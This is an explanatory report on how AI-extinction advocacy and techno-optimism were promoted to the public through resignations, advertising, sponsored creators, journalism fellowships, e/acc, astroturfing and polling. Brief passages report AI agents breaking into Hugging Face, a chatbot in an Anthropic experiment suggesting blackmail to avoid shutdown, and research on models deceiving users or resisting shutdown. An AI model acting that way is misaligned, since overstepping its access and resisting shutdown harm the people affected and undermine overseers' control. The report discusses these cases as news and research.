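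The shortest list of signatories probably had the greatest effect on governments, because it included the people who ran the AI laboratories. Signing online takes a few seconds, and even 134,000 signatures is a small number for a country the size of the United States. The 2025 statement mattered more for showing that the cause had supporters on the populist right as well as the left than for how many people signed it.

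The Post found that the movement's new allies did not necessarily share its worst fears. Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told the paper that AI was the only issue on which Bannon, Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders were all "fighting for the same thing". He was talking about a later declaration of policy priorities, such as keeping humans in charge and holding AI companies accountable. Someone can support both of these priorities without believing that AI might kill everyone.

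### Resignation and alarm in September 2026

By the summer of 2026, advocates could cite real incidents instead of relying on thought experiments about paperclips. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and other leading laboratories had also had cyber incidents. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". A day later the post had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

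Hardly anyone outside the field had heard of Coxon, and Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun* says he became a notable critic of AI "literally overnight". His former colleagues helped by agreeing with him in public. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Leading researchers elsewhere backed him too. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential early paper on AI safety with Amodei, now saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026).

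Coxon knew people would suspect a publicity stunt, and he denied it in his post. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and so gave up a good deal of money. He kept shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but if he had wanted to profit by raising the value of AI companies, he would have made far more by staying at Anthropic until November.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, and Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, revived the charge that talk of human extinction helps AI companies. Marx thought the companies' damage to the environment was the greater threat. Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, called extinction a story that the AI industry had imposed on everyone else, though Bostrom and Yudkowsky were warning of extinction before OpenAI existed.

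The AI industry's own staff have become the most effective messengers for warnings about extinction. An engineer who says the product might kill people gets more attention than a philosopher who says the same, whether the engineer is sincere or trying to sell something.

Dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action within three days, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, promoted his bipartisan bill to require a human-operated "kill switch", and Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, wanted a special session. But the House had only four more working days before the election, and Republican leaders planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. One senior Democrat told Solender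 anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

OpenAI prolonged the coverage by disclosing six more cases of "concerning or unexpected" behaviour by its models. PBS News' *As AI behavior raises concerns, ex-researcher Jacob Coxon warns what may lie ahead* (2026) combined the disclosure with an interview with Coxon on 17 September. This combination made Coxon's prediction sound less speculative and gave viewers a reason to care about incidents they might otherwise have dismissed as technical faults.

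### Advertisements and sponsored videos

Advocates had earlier tried to persuade elites, and donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that strategy over a decade. Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who founded the nonprofit Palisade Research, explained why advocates had turned to the public at a 2026 event for online creators in Berkeley. He thought there was now plenty of research on how AI can escape human control, but too few people to explain it to the public.

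The largest known purchase is the Future of Life Institute's "Protect What's Human" campaign. *Protect what's human* (Combs, 2026) reports that it cost $8 million and included 60-second advertisements. Leading the Future spent roughly the same amount attacking Alex Bores. In the institute's *FLI launches multimillion dollar nationwide AI regulation campaign*, chief executive Anthony Aguirre talks about lost jobs, AI's intrusion into intimate life and its influence on young people, and asks for safety standards like those in other industries. He describes the campaign as "pro-human" rather than against technology.

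Advertisers who want public support for AI regulation have a practical reason to leave extinction in the background. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing veterans who now work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk last among worries about AI, behind jobs and human relationships. These advertisers would do better to start by talking about people's children. It would be a mistake to count all $8 million as money spent on convincing people that AI might kill them.

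Groups that pay online creators are often more direct. ControlAI has sponsored YouTube videos, including one titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". It had good reason to reach people through other channels, since its own had received just over 8,000 views for all its videos in 2025 and 2026.

| Effort | Known cost | Known reach |
|---|---|---|
| "Protect What's Human" advertisements | $8m | No published audience figure |
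| Future of Life Institute's fund for creators | $100,000 a month planned | 30 projects |
| A ControlAI collaboration on YouTube, 2025 | Price not public | 1.6m views |
| ControlAI's sponsored episode of SciShow | Price not public | 1.8m views |
| Coxon's resignation post | None known | More than 115m views in about a day |

X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, while a YouTube viewer has usually chosen to play the video, so the last row exaggerates the difference. Even so, no sponsored video in the table came close to the number of views for a single resignation. Skilful packaging can also attract viewers without a sponsor. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, said that one of his videos flopped until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", after which it got 10 million views. The video was about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested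 it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down, and Spartz found the detail about murder deep in the company's paper.

Sponsors differ in how much they ask of creators. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme whose final event Ladish addressed, required its dozen or so fellows to devote 60% of their output during it to AI's effects on society. Fellows could meet this requirement with videos about workplace automation, and one of them, Janet Oganah, posts mainly about jobs. Some videos backed by AI-risk groups only explain how researchers measure AI progress.

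ControlAI paid to reach the audience of Hank Green, the presenter whose SciShow channel made the sponsored episode, but evidently did not persuade him. Green told the Post that he wanted his viewers to hear a range of views, and that he leaned toward thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". The sponsorship may still have given ControlAI some of his credibility, since viewers trust a science channel more than they trust a campaign group.

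Viewers need to know who paid for a video. American endorsement rules mainly cover commercial products and apply less clearly to videos that promote an opinion about AI. YouTube requires creators to label paid promotion, but the label doesn't show how much they were paid. Nobody can therefore add up what AI-risk groups have paid creators, except where a group publishes its budget.

Sponsoring creators has embarrassed the movement. In September 2026, two days before Coxon's post, a blog that disputes mainstream climate science repeated a claim by the physicist and YouTuber Sabine Hossenfelder under the headline *I Was Offered Money to Tell You AI Will Kill Us* (Worrall, 2026). Creators often receive offers from sponsors, and such an offer would be ordinary advertising if the sponsorship were disclosed and the sponsor had no control over the script. But the headline fits the accusation that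 the warnings are a paid influence campaign, and David Sacks, the former White House adviser, was already blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI.

ControlAI also pays staff to speak to politicians directly. It says that it has briefed more than 150 British parliamentarians since November 2024 and that over 100 lawmakers support its campaign. In March 2026 one supporter, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI helped to draft it, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. Backbench amendments seldom become law.

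A proposal on the AI Alignment Forum, *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI* (artificial superintelligence), gives an idea of what campaigners would like to spend. The sum is more than six times the cost of the "Protect What's Human" campaign, and the 10% is a guess. One reader objected that warning powerful people about AI can make them want to have it first, citing Musk's part in starting OpenAI. That example is fair, but the governments that met at Bletchley heard the same warning, and Britain and the United States responded by setting up institutes to test AI models.

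### Fellowships for journalists

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, founded in 2022, places reporters in newsrooms for several months and pays them. It has advertised stipends of about $50,000 for early-career fellows. Its funders include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute. Its fellows have worked at outlets including Time, Bloomberg, The Verge, the Los Angeles Times and NBC News.

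In autumn 2025 a Tarbell fellow at NBC reported that OpenAI had sent legal threats to several nonprofits that had criticised it. The story mentioned the Future of Life Institute, among other groups. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that an organisation partly funded by the institute had paid the reporter. NBC then quietly added a note about the connection. OpenAI objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to its accuracy, and declined to comment to Tani.

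OpenAI's allies charge more broadly that newsrooms are accepting free labour from people with an ideology and tilting their coverage in return. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC and Vox Media, The Verge's parent company, replied that the newsrooms' editors, not Tarbell, supervised the fellows. An executive at one outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, said there was a strict firewall between its funding and what fellows wrote. Coefficient Giving said it had no involvement in coverage decisions.

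The fellows' published work gives the newsrooms some support. Tani found that fellows had written stories favourable to AI and stories critical of both Anthropic and OpenAI, which would be odd results for a campaign run on Anthropic's behalf. But a funder can affect coverage without choosing headlines. Paying for reporters who cover only AI increases the number of AI stories and can influence which young journalists become specialists. The Horizon fellowships in Congress can have the same kind of influence, which is just as hard to measure.

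Tani thought editors should be more careful about taking reporters from an outside organisation with a point of view, given how little the public trusts the press. His employer, Semafor, had taken a fellow earlier that year and ended the arrangement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. An expert on media ethics declined to give him an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

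AI companies pay news organisations too. Time and Vox Media have licensed their articles to OpenAI, and The Washington Post has a partnership with the company. These deals pay for the use of articles, not reporters' time, but a struggling publisher might hesitate to offend either kind of funder. The Post disclosed its partnership in its investigation of the AI-risk groups, but NBC told readers about Tarbell's funding only after OpenAI complained. The delay made it look as if NBC had something to hide, even though its story was accurate.

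## How techno-optimism found its audience

Techno-optimism reached the public mainly through people who already had large audiences. Its most talked-about strand, effective accelerationism (e/acc), began with a few anonymous Twitter accounts in 2022 and has no known budget. Investors and founders adopted the label in 2023, and several of their allies held government posts by 2025. Large paid persuasion campaigns came later, and viewers often could not tell who was paying for them.

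### Forerunners

In 1993 the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within 30 years and that the human era would end soon afterward, an event he called the singularity. The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised a more optimistic version in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), in which computing power keeps growing exponentially and people merge with their machines by about 2045. Both camps inherited these ideas. Yudkowsky's institute was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and Andreessen's manifesto lists Kurzweil among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

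The philosopher Nick Land is on the same list. According to Mother Jones (2024), he belonged to a research group at the University of Warwick in the 1990s and wrote that capitalism was accelerating the world toward destruction, which he welcomed. He later turned against democracy and took up a form of eugenics. One software engineer called e/acc "Nick Land diluted for LinkedIn", but its founders have avoided crediting him, probably because of his reputation. Land posted in 2023 that he liked the movement.

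In 2011 Andreessen argued in "Why Software Is Eating the World" that software companies would take over large parts of the economy. In "It's Time to Build," published in April 2020, a few weeks into the pandemic, he asked why the United States couldn't make enough masks, tests and ventilators, and extended the complaint to housing, schools, factories and transport. He thought Americans had stopped wanting to build things. The essay wasn't about AI, and it appealed to people with different politics. The journalist Ezra Klein largely shared the frustration but blamed institutions that let too many people veto a project. Three years later Klein was one of the main critics of Andreessen's "Techno-Optimist Manifesto."

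### From anonymous accounts to a manifesto

The best-known e/acc account, "Beff Jezos", mixed physics with jokes and insults aimed at effective altruists. In 2023, much more prominent people joined in. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, added "e/acc" to his display name, and in September he co-hosted a panel on which Jezos appeared as a muscular, bare-chested avatar. Y Combinator had invested in dozens of AI companies since the start of that year.

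Andreessen published his Techno-Optimist Manifesto on 16 October 2023. He argues that growth is the source of nearly everything good, and that technology is the only source of growth that doesn't run out. In his account, markets turn technology into cheap goods and profits, which pay for more technology. He calls this cycle the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from Land. He considers intelligence and energy most important because every other product depends on them. If AI and power become "too cheap to meter", he expects physical goods to become as cheap as pencils.

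The manifesto mentions existential risk only in a list of names for what Andreessen calls a six-decade demoralisation campaign against technology. The list also includes "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He gives his reasons for dismissing the risk in a June 2023 essay, "Why AI Will Save the World". He argues that AI is code that people write, own and control, and that it is a category error to say it might want to kill anyone, because it did not evolve to fight for survival. He also complains that believers in the risk offer no testable hypothesis, and he compares them to the campaigners for Prohibition, whose sincere moral crusade made money for bootleggers.

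AI-risk researchers reply that a system doesn't need desires to be dangerous. A chess program blocks its opponent's plans without wanting anything, and a more capable system pursuing some other goal could block attempts to switch it off. The complaint about testing is weaker now that researchers run experiments on whether models deceive their users or resist shutdown, though those experiments are far from showing that AI would kill everyone.

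The business press was also critical. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, liked the vision of abundance but thought Andreessen was attacking straw men. Meyer asked who was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and why Andreessen counted the lives AI might save but not the lives it might end. Andreessen could answer the first question fairly easily, because a pause on the most capable general models would probably slow some medical uses too, but the second is harder for him.

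About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI could prevent half of those deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to the deaths of 30 million people, about 0.37% of the world's 8.2 billion. The delay would save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.37 percentage points, even without counting future generations. Someone who shares Verdon's view that the risk is close to zero would refuse the delay, while someone who puts it at 10% should accept if the extra year cut the risk to 9.6% or less. Andreessen's charge of murder therefore depends on how large the risk is and whether a delay would reduce it, and the manifesto discusses neither.

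Mother Jones made a different objection, to the claim that e/acc supporters are obeying the "thermodynamic will of the universe". It argued that growth isn't necessarily good even if nature tends toward it. The objection is sound against e/acc's founding documents but weaker against Andreessen, who relies mostly on economic history.

In November 2023, Vitalik Buterin, the Ethereum cofounder who had given the Future of Life Institute a large cryptocurrency donation, wrote the most sympathetic of the well-known replies to the manifesto. He agreed that technology has made life much better and that delaying it usually leads to more deaths, but he made an exception for AI because it could become a new kind of mind, more capable than people. He proposed speeding up technologies that favour defence over attack, such as vaccines and secure software, and called this "d/acc". The idea attracted people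 who disliked both the manifesto and calls to pause AI development.

Forbes revealed on 1 December 2023 that Guillaume Verdon ran the Beff Jezos account. He had worked on quantum computing at Google and founded an AI hardware startup. The article showed that Verdon, e/acc's leading voice, stood to gain if companies built more AI, but it also made him much better known. Later that month, he discussed the movement at length on Lex Fridman's popular podcast.

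### Followers, podcasts and products

A founder with a large following can reach more people with one post than most campaign groups reach in a year. Elon Musk had 218 million followers on X in March 2025, according to PolitiFact, though his account doesn't clearly belong to either the techno-optimist or the existential-risk camp.

Podcasts let investors talk for hours with friendly hosts. After the manifesto, Andreessen promoted e/acc on several of them, describing it as a defence of capitalism and innovation. *All-In*, which David Sacks and three other wealthy investors started in 2020, became an important channel for the industry's views. WNYC's *The theory taking the rich by storm*, an NPR report, says that the fund manager Gavin Baker told the *All-In* hosts that opposition to data centres was starting to look like a campaign funded by the Chinese Communist Party. The theory spread among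 Silicon Valley's wealthy despite a lack of evidence that China was paying local activists.

New products probably did more for optimism than any essay. At OpenAI's developer conference on 6 November 2023, Sam Altman said that 100 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many of them had found it useful and had never heard of Andreessen. Companies pay for launches to win customers, so the cost of a launch should not be counted as advocacy spending. Launches also help existential-risk advocates, as GPT-4's did in 2023.

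### The OpenAI board crisis

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, a month after the manifesto appeared. The board said he had not been "consistently candid" with it but gave no details, so other people supplied the explanation.

Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on Saturday afternoon, according to *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023). He also reposted a thread in which another founder told "Doomer people" that they had used their one chance on a "ridiculous stunt". The Beff Jezos account said that effective altruists had always planned to infiltrate companies, and it advised founders to choose boards friendly to e/acc. Sacks wanted OpenAI to reinstate Altman, replace the board with founders and investors who had money at stake, and turn the nonprofit into an ordinary company.

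In Fortune that Sunday, Lichtenberg presented the dispute as accelerationists against doomers, with Musk leading the doomers. This gave readers a simple explanation of a confusing event and introduced many of them to both labels.

The suspicion that effective altruism drove OpenAI's board to remove Sam Altman was probably mostly wrong. Emmett Shear, briefly the interim chief executive, said the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety. Helen Toner, a director at the time, later said that Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the board, and that its members had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. The suspicion did have some basis, because Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and another director had ties to effective altruism.

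The crisis gave the accelerationists free worldwide publicity. It also hurt AI-risk advocates, who appeared responsible for an unexplained decision that nearly destroyed a popular company.

### How organised e/acc was

Mother Jones describes e/acc as a few men assembling a canon from tweets, group chats and newsletters. Nobody has identified an e/acc foundation, membership body or grant programme, and the movement's beliefs help to explain why. Jezos wrote that giving to charity is "a waste" because a charity doesn't grow by itself as a company does, and he told followers to invest in startups instead. Supporters who took this advice would have had little reason to fund an e/acc organisation.

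For many supporters, the effective accelerationism (e/acc) label was mainly a way to find like-minded people. Maxwell Foley, who wrote for a newsletter that took a middle position between e/acc and the doomers, told Mother Jones that it helped people in technology network. Smith (2023), in *Can Marc Andreessen’s e/acc techno-optimist vision work in fusty old Europe?*, found that founders were displaying the label on their profiles, as some had earlier done with pictures of cartoon apes.

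People who used the label wanted such different things that the movement can hardly have had a common programme. Arturo de Pablo, who was starting an AI company in Madrid, told Smith that builders shouldn't think about regulation or safety because they would work out how to control the technology later. Erik Kannike, of an Estonian defence company, promoted a European variant called "eu/acc". He thought the European Union's AI Act gave companies useful clarity, and he approved of its privacy rules.

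404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* says that Andreessen put into words a position that technology executives and anonymous posters already held. That fits the financial evidence, since Andreessen Horowitz had its fortune, audience and lobbyists before its cofounder posted "E/acc!" The label supplied moral language for an existing interest in light regulation. The anonymous posters influenced how rich people talked about AI, but there is little sign that they controlled any of the money.

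### Access to the White House

Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Donald Trump in July 2024 and explained on their podcast that they objected to the Biden administration's policies on AI, cryptocurrency and mergers. *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (Masnick, 2026) highlights a further complaint from Horowitz, who said they had tried to meet President Biden and failed, and had asked at least six times to see the head of the financial markets regulator. They had, however, met Biden's chief of staff, his national security adviser and his commerce secretary.

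Masnick concludes that they cared about access and power all along. The complaint suggests access mattered to them, but they also had a real disagreement over policy. Biden had signed an order in October 2023 requiring developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. He made Sacks his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and former Andreessen Horowitz staff took other posts. In February the vice-president, JD Vance, told the Paris summit that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. He also suggested that companies asking for regulation might want to crush their competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. The United States and Britain then declined to sign the summit's declaration.

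The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, and the president presented it at an event co-hosted by All-In, a podcast run by investors, one of them a White House adviser. The plan called for fewer regulations, faster permits for data centres and more exports of American AI. Agencies would also consider a state's AI rules when awarding some federal funding. But the plan also backed research on understanding and controlling AI models, as well as tests for national security risks, which AI-risk groups had wanted for years.

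When Leading the Future launched a month later, Fortune (2025) reported that the super PAC network would follow Sacks's approach to regulation. By then, the White House, the investors and the industry's election funders all favored the same approach.

The investors and the administration were less united in 2026. Platformer reported that a powerful new model had made officials who once sneered at AI safety reconsider it. In May, calls from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks still stopped an order on oversight of new models. But by late June, Masnick wrote that Trump was shutting down the industry the investors had backed him to protect, and 404 Media called him a "decel" president. The investors could still reach Trump but could no longer count on his agreement. The public was turning against them too, and by October their super PACs were changing tactics in response to what Sledge described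 as a bipartisan backlash.

### Build American AI's paid persuasion

*You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that in November 2025 Sacks put the budget of the supposed "Doomer Industrial Complex" at $1 billion. That is a believable total for several years of AI-risk philanthropy, but most of that money went to research and training.

The same month, Leading the Future announced that its nonprofit affiliate, Build American AI, would spend $10 million promoting AI and a national framework for regulating it. This is slightly more than the $8 million for the Future of Life Institute's advertising campaign, but Build American AI has not published what it spent. Federal records show that it had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025.

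Build American AI said that more than 500,000 people had signed up as "grassroots" advocates. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* used data from Google and Meta to show that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 on advertisements asking for sign-ups, or roughly $1 to $1.20 per sign-up. The advertisements had 10 million to 12 million views by early March 2026. If they produced every sign-up, about one view in 20 to 24 led to one. That rate is very high for online advertising, so some people may have signed up without the advertisements.

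Many of these supporters are probably real, but they may not have known what they were supporting. One advertisement said Congress "must act now", which sounds like a call for regulation, but the group's template letter to legislators asked them to remove unnecessary rules. Brad Carson, who helps lead the rival Public First network, called the list "vaporware". The cryptocurrency industry had used a similar list to argue that ordinary voters shared its views, which seems to have helped it with politicians. Build American AI didn't answer Transformer's questions about the sign-ups.

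Its director, Nathan Leamer, had responded to an earlier article, Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy*, by pointing out that the publication and its staff had ties to Open Philanthropy and the Tarbell Center. Those ties are worth disclosing, but they don't affect the advertising data, which anyone can check.

The group also paid online creators. Taylor Lorenz, a journalist who covers influencers, learned of the campaign when an agency offered her money to take part. Her May 2026 WIRED article, *A Dark-Money Campaign Is Paying Influencers to Frame Chinese AI*, describes two phases. In the first, lifestyle influencers promoted American AI and innovation. The second presented China's progress as a threat, with agencies offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*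 lists jobs, data privacy and national security among the suggested subjects.

According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns against the large technology companies, the agencies looked for "left-of-center" creators whose audiences were mostly women interested in lifestyle and family, and the posts did not disclose the funding. AI-risk groups also pay creators, but in the cases Lorenz found, viewers could not tell that they were watching an advertisement or who had paid for it. Nobody has established how many videos the group bought or whether the videos changed anyone's mind.

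A larger set of posts is harder to trace. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote mostly pro-industry articles. Model Republic belongs to the Midas Project, a watchdog that criticises AI companies. Its reporter followed shortened links through a tracking address that seems to belong to Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators for clicks or sign-ups. He identified at least two dozen AI-related campaigns. Only one post disclosed that it was an advertisement and named Build American AI. Other posts promoted articles by an adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group linked to Sacks.

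The tracking evidence for the marketing firm's involvement is good, but the evidence for who most of its clients were is weak. Several campaigns attacked OpenAI as "woke", so it seems unlikely that OpenAI's president paid for them through Leading the Future. Urban Legend declined to comment. Model Republic's *Another AI bill, another suspiciously coordinated influencer campaign* describes similar posts against a Florida bill on data centres, and it is also unknown who paid for those.

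### The fake reporter and the anonymous accounts

In April 2026 Nathan Calvin of Encode AI received an interview request from "Michael Chen", a reporter for a news site called Acutus. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, could find no such reporter. He reported in Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that a detection tool had classified 69% of the site's 94 articles as entirely AI-written and another 28% as partly AI-written. Detectors can be wrong, but the site's code also included a button for generating a story draft and a field for the AI interviewer's questions. On a typical article, 44 seconds passed between the first correction and the last.

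Johnston linked the site to Targeted Victory, the consultancy tied to Leading the Future. According to Obsolete, the super PAC replied that a vendor had used Acutus without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. The super PAC thus acknowledged a connection through the vendor, but its reply does not show who chose the articles attacking the industry's critics or whether anyone at Leading the Future approved them.

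Lorenz and Johnston then connected Build American AI to two anonymous X accounts. "Doomers are dumb" mocked people worried about AI. "John Doomer" pretended to be one of them and posted an image of an assault rifle two weeks before the attack on Altman's home. People associated with the super PAC had blamed that attack on this kind of language. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported that Build American AI admitted in early June 2026 that an outside vendor was behind several anonymous accounts.

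The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges* treats the posts as a deliberate attempt to make AI-risk advocates look violent. That may be right, because it's hard to think of an innocent reason for one vendor to run accounts on both sides. But the vendor may have meant "John Doomer" as crude parody, and no published evidence shows that Build American AI ordered or saw the violent posts. Nothing connects the posts with the attack itself, either.

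OpenAI's role is also disputed. Leamer named the company as a corporate funder of Build American AI in a text message to a Transformer reporter. OpenAI denied giving the group any money or other support, and says that Greg Brockman and his wife support Leading the Future in a personal capacity. Leamer may have been referring loosely to the Brockmans. Build American AI doesn't disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check who is right. Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, says congressional offices routinely treat the super PAC's positions as OpenAI's.

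## What polls and media studies say about attention, and whether money explains it

About half of American adults are more concerned than excited about AI. That share has hardly changed since 2023, although both camps have since spent far more on persuasion. People who worry about AI mostly mention jobs, privacy, children and electricity bills, and far fewer mention extinction. Donor-funded advocacy may have added to the unease but probably did not create most of it.

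### Measuring attention

No single number shows how visible an idea is. The usual measures can rank the two camps differently.

| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| News counts | Articles that mention a subject | Whether anyone read them, and how prominent the subject was |
| Share of quoted sources | Who gets to explain AI to readers | People who influence a story without appearing in it |
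| Search data | How often people look something up | Why they looked, and what they concluded |
| Name recognition | Who has heard of a person or group | Whether they know or share that person's views |
| Opinion polls | What people answer when asked | Whether they had thought about it before |

Name recognition can't always be credited to one side. Nearly everyone has heard of Elon Musk, for example, but he has both warned about extinction and built an AI company. View counts are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows how many of the people who saw Jacob Coxon's resignation post agreed with him.

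### What AI news is about

Before ChatGPT, companies supplied much of the news about AI. In 2018 Oxford's Reuters Institute examined eight months of AI reporting in six mainstream British outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives, according to its *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Journalists often repeated companies' claims about what AI could do and treated AI mainly as a private commercial matter, with little for governments to decide.

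So optimism about AI had plenty of free publicity years before anyone called it effective accelerationism, because the companies were launching products, which they would have done anyway.

A similar count today would be harder to interpret because many of the best-known people warning about extinction work or have worked in the industry. A high share of industry sources therefore no longer means that coverage is favourable.

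More recent studies have counted which dangers the news covers. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted articles about AI's negative effects from six regions of the world into categories. These are the North American results:

| Kind of risk | Share of coverage |
|---|---|
| Societal | 50.9% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | 14.1% |
| Content safety | 7.6% |
| Existential | 6.7% |

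The shares add up to 112%, so some articles evidently fell into more than one category. Existential risk appeared in about one article in 15 overall, and in 9.0% of articles in both Europe and the Middle East. Since these were articles about harm, the share in all AI news, including product launches and company results, is probably lower. Existential risk was far from dominating the news, though it got more coverage than one might expect for a harm that has never occurred.

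The choice of outlets strongly affects the results of studies like this. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared coverage of AI risks across countries and political leanings, using about 12,400 articles. Almost two-thirds were American, and three business publications (Forbes, Fortune and Business Insider) supplied a quarter of the American articles. The Guardian supplied 38% of the British ones. People who get their news from local television or YouTube would see a different mix of coverage, and both camps have funded online video.

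Both studies also came out before September 2026, when Coxon's resignation and OpenAI's disclosures made loss of control a top news story. The existential-risk share must have been higher that month, but by how much and for how long is unknown.

### Trends in American opinion

The nonpartisan Pew Research Center has the longest consistent polling series. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. The results below are from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

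| Year | More excited | More concerned | More concerned, ages 18–29 | More concerned, ages 50–64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 37% | 31% | 41% |
| 2022 | 15% | 38% | 29% | 43% |
| 2023 | 10% | 52% | 42% | 59% |
| 2024 | 11% | 51% | 39% | 56% |
| 2025 | 10% | 50% | 47% | 52% |
| 2026 | 9% | 52% | 55% | 47% |

Nearly all of the change in the overall figure came between 2022 and 2023. The figure has been flat since then, but concern has risen by 13 points among people under 30 and fallen by 12 points among people aged 50 to 64.

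Most Americans also think AI is moving too fast. In February 2026, 63% of Pew's respondents said so, and 2% said it was moving too slowly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The AP-NORC Center, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and a research organisation at the University of Chicago, asked a similar question between 24 and 28 September, about two weeks after Coxon resigned. In that poll, 64% said too fast and 8% said too slow (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

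The two results differ more than they appear to, because Pew let people answer that they weren't sure, and 16% did. Among those who gave an opinion, 75% thought AI was moving too fast, compared with about 65% in the AP-NORC poll. The AP-NORC figure therefore shows no obvious effect from the September alarm, although differences between the pollsters could hide one.

Pew's later survey, *Americans’ Views of AI Turned More Negative in 2026* (Park, 2026), does show that by mid-October more people were worried that AI was moving too fast. But the worries that stand out are about the environment and schools, and young adults drove the increase in both.

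Public trust in the institutions managing AI is low. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government could regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten had little or no confidence that American companies would develop it responsibly. Labow found that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, while 23% trusted the Democrats and 21% trusted the Republicans.

### General unease and fear of extinction

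None of these questions mentions extinction. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be afraid of losing a job or tired of seeing chatbots in every app. About eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That is close to what AI-risk advocates ask for, but someone who only wants a doctor to check a computer's diagnosis would give the same answer.

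*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) includes interviews with participants that show how these fears mix. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, said his main concern was self-driving trucks taking jobs, including his own. He also mentioned the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill nearly everybody, and said people relate to it. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, uses AI to prepare lessons but worries about children and privacy.

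*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) offers a more direct comparison, based on a June 2024 survey in which 4,800 Americans rated AI's existential risks, present harms and benefits on a scale from 1 to 10. Respondents thought AI was less capable of causing a catastrophe than of causing present harms or bringing benefits, and they rated a catastrophe as less likely. They expected all three to have about the same impact if they happened. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, so anyone who expected a catastrophe in 2045 would have given a low rating. Even so, the result agrees with the Seismic Foundation's finding that the public ranks existential risk last among its worries about AI.

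Question wording can change the picture by more than years of campaigning seem to have done. Some examples:

- Pew offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer, and 37% take it. An Ipsos question asks only whether people agree that products using AI make them nervous, and 63% do, according to RealClearPolling's *To AI or Not To AI?*
- A Fox News poll in December 2025 made voters choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose care. Many people want both, though, since about half of AP-NORC's respondents considered promoting innovation highly important.
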